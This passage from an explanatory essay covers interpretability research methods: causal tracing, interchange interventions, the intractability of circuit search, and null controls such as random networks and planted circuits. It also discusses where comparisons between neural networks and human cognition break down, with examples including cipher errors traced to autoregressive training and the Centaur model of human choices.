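We can also know that a part matters without knowing what it does, which is the subject of the third principle. Ablating a layer could lower the probability of "Paris" because the layer looks up the capital, or because it extracts a capital that earlier layers have already looked up. A probe on the vector for "France" in later layers could distinguish these explanations. If the layer looks up the capital, "Paris" should disappear from that vector after the ablation, but if the layer only extracts it, "Paris" should remain.

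The fourth principle is to find out how the roles depend on one another. In attribute extraction, leaving out the joint boost, the subject and the relation contribute separately. Removing the first lowers the score of "Paris" by 3 in the invented example, removing the second lowers it by 2, and removing both should lower it by 5:

$$\Delta_{\text{both}} = \Delta_{\text{subject}} + \Delta_{\text{relation}}$$

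The relation might instead select from the attributes that the subject has retrieved. If so, removing the subject's contribution would leave nothing to select, and removing the relation as well would make little further difference. The researcher would have to check that later layers were not compensating for either ablation.

Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend testing what stays constant across conditions, then using the result to reconsider the original unit. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), causal tracing pointed to early feed-forward layers in GPT and Llama models, but to early attention layers in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. "Feed-forward layers store facts" is therefore too broad a claim about transformers. All these models might still recall facts through the same steps, but the study compared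 locations and did not establish this.

Hu and colleagues caution that conclusions about all five principles depend partly on how the researcher measured them. Choe and colleagues ran into this problem. Restoring early attention activations in the Qwen-based models had a large effect, but a second test, which cut the flow of information through those layers, hardly reduced it. They decided that the second test had not suppressed attention properly and ran a third, which set the layers' contributions to zero and supported the first result. Their explanation is plausible, although setting activations to zero can also disrupt a model for unrelated reasons.

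### Comparing a procedure with the network

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a framework for testing a proposed procedure more formally. Researchers write down the procedure with its intermediate values, specify which activations in the network correspond to each value, and then make the same swap in the procedure and the network.

Suppose the proposed procedure first retrieves a country's attributes and then selects the one that the prompt asks for. The researcher runs it on "The capital of France is" and "The currency of Japan is", then replaces France's attributes with Japan's in the first run. The procedure now outputs "Tokyo", which is the answer to neither prompt. If the researcher swaps the corresponding activations in the network and it also answers "Tokyo", the two agree on this pair. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention, and the overall score is

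$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the procedure agree}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the procedure is an exact abstraction of the network, and a lower score measures how closely the procedure approximates the network. In practice, researchers test only a sample of swaps, so even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the untested ones.

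Which activations are swapped matters as much as the score. Replacing the whole first-layer vector for "France" with the one for "Japan" is nearly the same as typing "Japan", so almost any model that knows Japan's capital would pass, whatever procedure it used. A more demanding test would swap only the activations that supposedly hold the capital. If they do, the model should give Tokyo as the capital of France but still give the euro as its currency.

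The researcher also has to decide how complex a mapping to allow between activations and values. Most studies allow only linear mappings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. A powerful enough mapping can perform computations that the researcher then attributes to the network, much as a flexible probe can learn a task itself. Restricting the mapping avoids this problem but could hide a real match if the network represents the value non-linearly. A high score therefore supports a procedure only under an assumption about how the network represents information, and more than one procedure may score highly.

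### Starting from parts, theory or use

An interchange intervention needs a procedure to test, and researchers disagree about where that procedure should come from. Chris Olah has argued for studying networks "without a priori theories", by examining and disturbing small components and building up to larger explanations from the results. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has a similar view of the brain. He points out that most of our words for behaviour are older than neuroscience, and there is little guarantee that each one corresponds to a distinct brain mechanism. The same could be true of "factual recall" in a language model. When Merullo and colleagues deleted low-curvature weights, both factual recall and arithmetic got worse, although people would normally put them in separate categories.

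John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that neuroscientists need higher-level concepts, drawn from the study of behaviour, to understand what neurons do. Marr had earlier used bird flight to make the point, arguing that one should begin with aerodynamics rather than the material of feathers. Vilas and colleagues add that nobody works without theory, since even the choice of which parts and behaviours to study rests on assumptions. Zhonghao He and colleagues identify three assumptions in mechanistic interpretability: that features are the basic units, that weights connect them into circuits, and that the same features and circuits recur across models. Work that returns to neurons has already put the assumption about features as basic units in question.

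Theory-led work also has a limitation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a search for a specified algorithm can't discover one that nobody has specified. For example, someone who tested only whether Claude adds 36 and 59 by the method taught in school could have found that it doesn't, but would not have discovered the two parallel calculations that Claude uses instead.

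A third group cares less about where an explanation comes from than about what people can do with it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, take this view for the purposes of their proofs. They want a short description of a network that lets someone predict or control its behaviour precisely. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, treats prediction and control as legitimate goals but distinguishes them from explanation. Thompson also distinguishes explanation from the feeling of understanding, which people can have about a false theory, and warns against preferring an explanation because it is simple, since the true one may be complicated.

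The editing experiments partly support both sides. ROME could change facts at layers where tracing had not found them, so controlling a model does not require a correct account of where it stores information. But when Guo and colleagues based their edits on an account of the intermediate steps, the edits held up better under new question formats and retraining. A pragmatist who wants control beyond the original prompt therefore also has a reason to care about the mechanism.

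### Circuits that are too hard to find

Adolfi and colleagues proved that many searches for the circuit behind a network's behaviour are intractable, which limits working from the bottom up even with full access to the network. One example is the search for a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output by itself. Even 100 neurons have $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $10^{30}$. A program need not try them all, but finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

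This holds when the circuit has to work for just one input. Finding one that works for every possible input is believed to be even harder. The difficulty remains in shallow networks, and there is no efficient way to guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

Adolfi and colleagues also found feasible searches. A program can efficiently find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without. The full network works and an empty one does not, so if the program removes neurons in a fixed order, removing one of them must break the circuit. By repeatedly halving the range it searches, the program can find such a neuron among a million in about 20 tests. However, the circuit may contain many other neurons that contribute nothing.

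Removing components one at a time can also mislead. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three components, two of which cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three changes the output, so all of them look essential, but the one outside the cancelling pair would be enough alone. Researchers could make the same mistake with language models whose neighbouring layers partly cancel. Hadad and colleagues also used software that proves properties of networks to find circuits in image models. These circuits stay faithful across a whole range of inputs, whereas circuits chosen by testing sample inputs could fail when those inputs changed slightly.

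The intractability proofs concern the worst case for simple feed-forward networks, which are also components of transformers. Trained networks could have some structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, but think the experiments so far count against it. Programs for other NP-complete problems often work well in practice, and the one-input version of the circuit search can be translated into a form they accept.

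*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) had already connected such results to the dispute over whether to study a system's parts or its functions first. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* likewise disputes that complete access to networks gives cognitive scientists a shortcut to theories. The proofs do not settle which approach is better, but they give theory a practical use in proposing circuits to check. Finding a small circuit can be intractable, but checking a proposed one on a given input takes a single run. A researcher who expects lookup to happen at the subject's tokens and extraction at the end of the prompt has a specific circuit to check. Checking it on every possible input would still be hard.

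## Testing the methods on systems whose answer is known

A researcher who checks a proposed circuit with a faulty method may accept a wrong explanation, so the methods need testing too. Researchers can run a method on a system that contains nothing to find, where any discovery is a false alarm. They can also run it on a system whose workings they already know, to see what it gets right and what it misses.

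### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a standard analysis of the time identified voxels in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each voxel separately and did not correct for the number of tests.

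A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20 when no effect exists. If a researcher tests 300 voxels in a dead brain, the average number of false positives is

$$300 \times 0.05 = 15$$

If the 300 tests are independent, the chance of getting no false positives is $0.95^{300}$, or about one in five million. Neighbouring voxels tend to share noise, so false positives often form clusters that look like a small active region. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each voxel needs a p-value below about 0.00017. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but makes weak real effects harder to detect.

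Interpretability researchers often run far more than 300 tests. The search for a language network in Llama-3-8B covered 131,072 units, and about 6,550 of them would pass an uncorrected 5% test even if none responded differently to sentences and nonwords. Ranking the units and keeping the top 1% doesn't avoid the problem, because every ranking has a top 1%, even when all the differences are noise. Researchers need a further test. For example, Kryvosheieva and colleagues located units using separate halves of the sentences and compared the results.

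### Reading a mental process off an active region

Even when activity in a brain region is real, its meaning may be unclear. If a region becomes active while people look at photographs of a politician, and earlier studies found it active during fear, a researcher might conclude that the politician frightens people. Russell Poldrack criticised this kind of argument, called reverse inference, in 2006. It is unreliable because most brain regions take part in many mental processes.

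For example, suppose the region is active in 80% of tasks that involve fear and 40% of tasks that don't, and that 20% of all tasks involve fear. Then

$$P(\text{fear} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The activity raises the probability of fear from 20% to 33%, so fear is still the less likely explanation. If the region were active in only 2% of the other tasks, the probability would be 91%. A researcher therefore has to know how often the region is active without fear, and studies of fear alone can't establish that.

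The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If a feature is active whenever a model writes a lie, a researcher may label it "deception" and treat later activity as a sign that the model is deceiving someone. But the feature might also be active when the model writes fiction or explains how a confidence trick works. Before using the label as evidence, the researcher has to measure how often the feature is active in honest text.

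### Probes on networks with random weights

The closest counterpart of a dead salmon is an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted whether the review was positive better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

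The salmon's brain carried no information about the photographs, so the active voxels were noise. A random network, by contrast, receives the review and turns "wonderful" and "awful" into different vectors, and a probe can learn from the labels which vectors go with praise. This correlation is real, so correcting for the number of tests would not remove it, but it is no evidence that BERT has learned anything about sentiment.

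Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. A researcher creates $B$ networks of the same design with random weights, applies the same method to each and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that match or beat the trained one}}{B + 1}$$

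They tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each.

| Task and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review (BERT) | Every layer did better, with large effects | No layer was reliably better, though the effect grew in later layers |
| Part of speech (BERT) | Probes did better than always giving the most common label | Only the middle layers were reliably better, with much smaller effects |
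| Location of a named place (Pythia-160m) | The word vectors alone did better, by about 100 standard deviations | The final layers did better, by about 25 standard deviations |

For the places, the random networks kept their trained word vectors, so this comparison tested what the later layers had learned to add. The word vectors explained only about 12% of the variation in location, even though the effect was 100 standard deviations. Standard deviations measure an effect against the spread of the baseline, so a small effect can be many standard deviations if the baseline hardly varies. One of the published figures also seems to be wrong, because the paper describes random layers as making location harder to read but gives a value of 38% after them, which is higher than the 12% for the word vectors.

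BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the sentiment result. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. If even one random network does at least as well as the trained one, the p-value rises to at least 0.095. A researcher who tests all 12 of BERT's layers and corrects for multiple comparisons, as the salmon study showed is necessary, would need at least 239 random networks.

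### Features and circuits in random networks

Other methods also give plausible results on random networks. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some maps meant to show which pixels an image classifier relies on still look convincing after the classifier's weights are randomised.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described each feature from examples, and they tested whether the description helped to identify the tokens that activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. As a control, they replaced the word vectors with fresh noise for every token,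 and the scores fell close to chance.

The descriptions of features in random networks may have been correct. Those features tended to respond to one token or a few, and "responds to the word 'river'" is an easy description to write and test. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers only in trained networks. The score measures how well someone can describe a feature, so it doesn't show whether training produced it.

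Some measures do separate trained networks from random ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares how features relate to one another in different models, and reports very low similarity between features from random and trained networks. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

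Randomising the autoencoder instead of the network tests whether its scores depend on what it learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on ordinary language models while holding some of the autoencoder's own weights at or near random values. The partly random versions came close to the fully trained ones on four standard measures:

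| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These autoencoders were only partly random. In one version, training could move each feature's direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to the starting point, so the autoencoder could learn a good deal. The other versions completely fixed either the directions or the patterns that activate the features, but training could adjust the rest. The scores are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, but they don't show that it has found none.

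Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from features they had chosen. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and the researchers set the autoencoders to match both numbers. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, chiefly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features were unrelated to one another, which may not be true in a language model. But an autoencoder that misses most of the features in such a simple case could do the same in a real model, where researchers have no list of the true features to check against.

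Circuit searches can produce false discoveries. In a 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks exhaustively and found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in networks with random weights.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a close relative. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They used the first ten seconds of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its "behaviours".

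In the lesion experiment, the researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game stopped | 1,565 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| One game stopped | 186 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

A transistor on this chip carries out a tiny step in a general operation, such as adding two binary digits, so it would be misleading to call some of the last 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors", as a neuroscientist who knew nothing about computers might. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a digit, and only *Donkey Kong* uses that carry before drawing its first picture. Disabling the transistor would stop only *Donkey Kong*, although any program might need the same carry. The list of specialised transistors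 would also change if the researchers let the games run longer or added a fourth. The lesions accurately showed which transistors each game needed to start, but not what those transistors do.

Jonas and Kording then treated each time a transistor switched on as if it were a neuron firing, and measured each transistor's tuning to the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned, but they knew from the chip's design that the five they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and the transistors' activity changed between stages of the game.

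Analyses of the whole chip also gave results that resembled findings about brains. Average activity in different regions was rhythmic, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. A method for inferring how regions influence each other correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the influence in the other direction. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real parts of the chip, but finding them doesn't explain how it executes a program. Jonas and Kording found the matches by comparing the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, which a neuroscientist could not do with a brain.

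### Was the chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the study at a workshop before publication, some people said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains have many circuits that can stand in for one another, that their connections change as they learn, and that a chip runs separate software while in the brain "the software is the hardware".

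Sejnowski's point about software is the strongest objection to the lesion experiment. The same transistors run every game, so there was little reason to expect any of them to be specific to one. Training shapes a brain or a neural network for its tasks, so either is more likely to have parts that only one task needs. Redundancy is a weaker defense of the methods, because a lesion is harder to interpret when other parts compensate for the damage than it was on the chip. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, largely agreed with Jonas and Kording that researchers can link functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

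Jonas and Kording thought that better experiments would have taught them more. Starting a video game involves many operations at once. If they had made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition, lesions could have identified the transistors necessary for it. A theory would have helped as well, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. The study is therefore a stronger argument against collecting data from complicated behaviour without a hypothesis than against lesions or recordings in general. Researchers can run the better kind of experiment on a language model by giving it thousands of sums that differ only in whether they require a carry.

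### Testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that networks are a better test of these tools than a chip because they share more with brains, including parallel units and learned connections. Grace Lindsay and David Bau developed the proposal in a 2023 paper, whose abstract calls it a much-needed test of what the tools can do.

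Nobody knows exactly how a trained network works, so it may seem a strange choice for a test. Lindsay considers this an advantage. Researchers who know the answer can steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and a system with a simple, familiar design rewards methods that find only simple, familiar designs. In place of a known answer, Lindsay relies on further experiments. An analysis can produce:

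- nothing that anyone can interpret
- an intuition too vague to test
- a prediction that an experiment can test
- a prediction that the experiment confirms

For example, suppose a network has learned to recognise handwritten digits in noisy pictures, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns for the digit and patterns for the noise. If that description is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. If the prediction fails, researchers can't blame unrecorded neurons, as they could with a brain. Lindsay also recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and publishing every result, because a method that succeeds once in 20 attempts looks impressive if the other 19 are never published.

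However, a wrong explanation can still lead to a correct prediction. This approach also can't show how much a method has missed, because researchers would need to know what there is to find.

### Transformers with planted circuits

A tool called Tracr translates short programs written by researchers directly into a transformer's weights, so the network's circuit is known in advance. One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". These networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and they contain no superposition, so a method could do well on them and fail on networks that learned from data.

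In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used the programs to train transformers with more natural weights. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the transformer, then used interchange interventions to train the transformer to respond to each swap as the program did. Parts outside the intended circuit could still affect the answer, so they also trained the transformer to keep its answer unchanged when activations in those parts were swapped. Their collection has 86 transformers, and they trained the 16 in their main tests until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on new inputs.

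That training problem also matters for circuits in ordinary models. Even when a network passes every interchange test on the parts a researcher has matched to a procedure, other parts may still perform some of the computation.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 transformers to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep, although an earlier comparison on ordinary models had been inconclusive. A faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did badly, but a refined version was competitive with ACDC.

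More recent methods score highly on such models. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise which connections belong to a circuit, using transformers whose circuits were known, and then tested it on 16 others. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit connection above a randomly chosen one outside the circuit. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The median was 0.946, and the middle half of the cases fell between 0.841 and 0.980. A second method, which learns each circuit separately, had a median of 0.950.

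A method with a high AUROC can still produce a poor circuit. Suppose 20 of a transformer's 1,000 connections form the circuit. A method with an AUROC of about 0.95 might find 18 of those 20 but also select 10% of the other 980. The proposed circuit would then have 116 connections, 98 of them wrong.

Methods that succeed on planted circuits may also fail on ordinary language models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, includes models that learned from ordinary text, but nobody knows their true circuits for certain. In the best-known case, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Researchers worked out a circuit for this in GPT-2 by hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of search method and measure find different parts of that circuit, and that none recovers all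 of it. Some of the disagreement could be due to errors in the circuit itself, since researchers inferred it from experiments rather than planting it.

### When several explanations fit equally well

The salmon's active voxels disappear after a statistical correction because they were due to chance. Other errors remain however much data a researcher collects. Suppose a network has two pathways, A and B, and either can produce the right answer on its own. A researcher looking for the smallest sufficient circuit keeps A, ablates the rest and gets the right answer every time. Another researcher does the same with B. The two circuits are equally small, and both might easily beat every random network. Testing more inputs would make each researcher more confident without revealing the other pathway.

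Statisticians call a question like this non-identifiable, meaning that the planned observations can't single out one answer even in unlimited quantity. Méloux and colleagues consider this the root of many failures in interpretability. Real models often have redundant pathways, as their compensation for ablations shows. The remedy in this example is to ablate each pathway separately:

| Explanation | Answer with only A ablated | Answer with only B ablated |
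|---|---|---|
| A alone produces the answer | Wrong | Right |
| B alone produces the answer | Right | Wrong |
| Either pathway is enough | Right | Right |
| What the network does | Right | Right |

Preferring the simpler explanation would not have ruled out either A or B, because they are equally simple. In larger networks, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers then report every explanation that fits, rather than only the one their method happened to find.

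Repeating an analysis with different random starting values can reveal part of that set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting weights. The autoencoders shared just 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Agreement between repetitions would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

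### Which control answers which question

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Correct for the number of tests | Would chance produce this many positive results? |
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis | Could the method find a pattern where the labels mean nothing? |
| Randomise all the network's weights | Did training produce the result, or are the input and the architecture enough? |
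| Randomise the layers but keep the trained word vectors | Did the layers learn anything that the word vectors didn't already contain? |
| Fix part of an autoencoder at random values | Does its score depend on the features it learned? |
| Measure a feature on inputs without the supposed concept | Does its activity justify the label? |
| Run the method on a planted circuit | How much of a known mechanism does it find, and how much does it add by mistake? |
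| Repeat with new starting values and new data | Does the explanation depend on arbitrary choices? |
| Intervene where rival explanations predict different results | Which of the explanations that fit so far is wrong? |

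## Limits of the analogy between human and machine cognition

A finding about a network can pass all of these controls without showing that the network is like a human mind. The weakest claim of likeness is that an experiment devised for people or animals also supports sound conclusions about networks. A stronger claim is that people and a network share a behaviour, such as doing badly on the same questions. The strongest is that the same mechanism produces the behaviour in both. Researchers and journalists often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

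### Why a method can transfer without a shared mechanism

The logic of the double dissociation concerns only patterns of test scores, so it would also apply to a car. Donders's method of subtraction assumes that an extra step takes extra time, which is plausible for people but false for a transformer's layers, because every token goes through all of them. Before borrowing a method, a researcher has to check that its assumptions hold for the network, but the network doesn't have to resemble a brain.

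Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a shared behaviour does not establish a shared mechanism. Philosophers discuss this as multiple realisability, the thesis that physically different systems can have the same mental states or perform the same function. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s. A mechanical and an electronic cash register can follow the same procedure, while a decimal and a binary register reach the same totals by different procedures. Anyone who claims that a model and a person share a mechanism therefore has to say at which of Marr's levels they share it.

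McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reject the conclusion of some philosophers and psychologists that the study of the mind could ignore brains and neural networks. They give an example from chess. Someone who doesn't know the rules can see that the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, and guess that they all move in the same way. People could play with coconuts, because shape is not part of the rules, but in an ordinary set shape is a good clue to the rules. Similarly, a network's internals can help a researcher discover a procedure that other systems carry out differently. To find out whether people use that procedure, researchers have to test people.

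Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that the usual mistake is a logical fallacy, in which researchers conclude that a model does what people do because its outputs correlate with human data. A model that does what people do should produce such a correlation, but other models might produce it too, just as a street can be wet without rain. They accept that science does not proceed by deduction alone. A correlation can still favour a shared mechanism if systems without that mechanism would be unlikely to produce it.

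Engineers can change a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image network labels it a gibbon. Researchers who treat a network's successes as evidence of humanlike vision seldom treat such failures as evidence against it. They tend to conclude that the network needs some adjustment. This is inconsistent, because if matches with human behaviour count in favour of a shared mechanism, mismatches have to count against it.

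*A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) connects this habit to a change in what researchers want from networks. Before about 2010, connectionists built networks mainly to work out what their theories implied, and James McClelland warned that a good fit never proves that a model is the true explanation. Some later researchers have equated understanding a phenomenon with predicting it. Under that definition, a model that matched human performance perfectly would count as an explanation even if it worked in a completely different way from the human mind.

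### Differences that change what a behaviour means

Psychologists assume a lot about their participants, and some of their usual inferences become unreliable when the participant is a language model.

In people, a long digit span indicates a good working memory, and people with good working memories tend to reason well. This is one reason intelligence tests measure digit span. The models that Wang, Tomlin and colleagues tested could look the digits up in their context, so their perfect digit spans are no evidence that they reason well.

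A language model also has no bodily needs. Suppose an experimenter offers a choice between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4, and converts the points into money. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, so a person who takes the 3 points probably dislikes risk. A model doesn't need money for food or rent. If it takes the 3 points, it may be predicting what people usually choose, so the choice does not reveal how much it values money. Hunger and tiredness also can't explain why a model's answers get worse during a long session.

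A pupil who hears a correction and gets the next sum right has usually learned something that will last. A language model with fixed weights can use a correction only while it is in the model's context, though some chatbots save notes and insert them into later conversations. The separation between training and use also affects surveys. Lin warns that a model trained just before a major social movement can't reflect how that movement changed people's attitudes.

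Psychologists assume that someone who fills in a personality questionnaire is describing one fairly stable character, but a language model can answer as many different characters. In an experiment that Lin describes, researchers asked models to play an adult from the United States or South Korea. GPT-4 reproduced known personality differences between the two countries, but GPT-3.5 did not. The answers depended on the role and on the version of the model, so one set of answers is poor evidence of a stable personality in the model itself.

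Playing a role may also be superficial. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, asked models to approach a new research topic as a particular AI researcher would. A second model rated the results from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how well they matched the researcher's usual starting assumptions. On that scale, Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 with no information about the researcher's earlier work and 3.02 with it. Material from other researchers lowered the score to 2.74. The score rose to 3.55 when the model received the same researcher's work on the new topic, but that work could have supplied the content of the answer. The study used the introductions to published papers as a record of each researcher's thinking, and these are a polished substitute for actual thought. Even so, the result gives little reason to think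 the model had picked up an individual's way of thinking.

The last difference is that a language model first learns by predicting text. A person who can apply a simple procedure to one sentence can usually apply it to another of the same length, but a model's success may also depend on how common the sentence is.

### Errors that the training task predicts

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that researchers should ask what problem a language model had to solve in training, then work out which errors that problem would encourage. The problem here is autoregression, which means predicting each token from the tokens before it. They predicted, and tested, that accuracy would depend on how probable the task, the input and the correct output are as text, even in tasks where probability should not matter.

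A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. The most common shift is 13, which turns "cat" into "png". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable piece of text, but only 13% when it was improbable. It also did better with a shift of 13, which people have long used online to hide spoilers and the answers to jokes, than with rarer shifts that require the same procedure.

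Bayes' rule suggests how this could happen:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

For a system that decodes perfectly, the first factor on the right is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so the second factor makes no difference. An imperfect model might in effect set the first factor to 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.1 for an answer with one wrong word. If the wrong answer is 20 times as probable as the correct one as a piece of text, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, and the model gives the wrong answer the higher probability.

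People also misread unexpected words, so probability affects human reading too. But someone with a pencil and a copy of the alphabet should find probable and improbable messages almost equally easy to decode. McCoy and colleagues found the difference in language models' performance by analysing the task the models were trained on, and what people find difficult would have been a poor guide to it.

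In 2024 McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on rare versions of common tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more tokens when the answer was improbable. Newer models have since replaced o1, and a model that decodes one letter at a time or runs a short program could avoid these errors altogether. Even then, the number of tokens it writes might still depend on the answer's probability.

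### Centaur and human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on human behaviour to try to remove the differences between models and people that McCoy and colleagues had looked for. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. In one experiment, the text describes two slot machines and then records each key the person pressed and the points it won. They used this dataset, called Psych-101, to train Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's choices, and named the resulting model Centaur.

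They measured how well a model predicted $n$ choices with the average negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(\text{choice}_t \mid \text{text so far})$$

where a lower value is better. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
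|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The figures in the first row mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Psych-101 contained no gambling tasks with exactly three options and no studies of logical reasoning, so the last two tests required some generalisation. Guessing among three options gives an NLL of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The specialised model in the third row was therefore little better than guessing, so Centaur's advantage over it is less impressive than it looks.

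Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition and a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They describe turning the model into such a theory as the next task. They report that training on human choices made the model's activations slightly better at predicting brain activity. This result faces the same objections as other brain scores.

### What the critics tested

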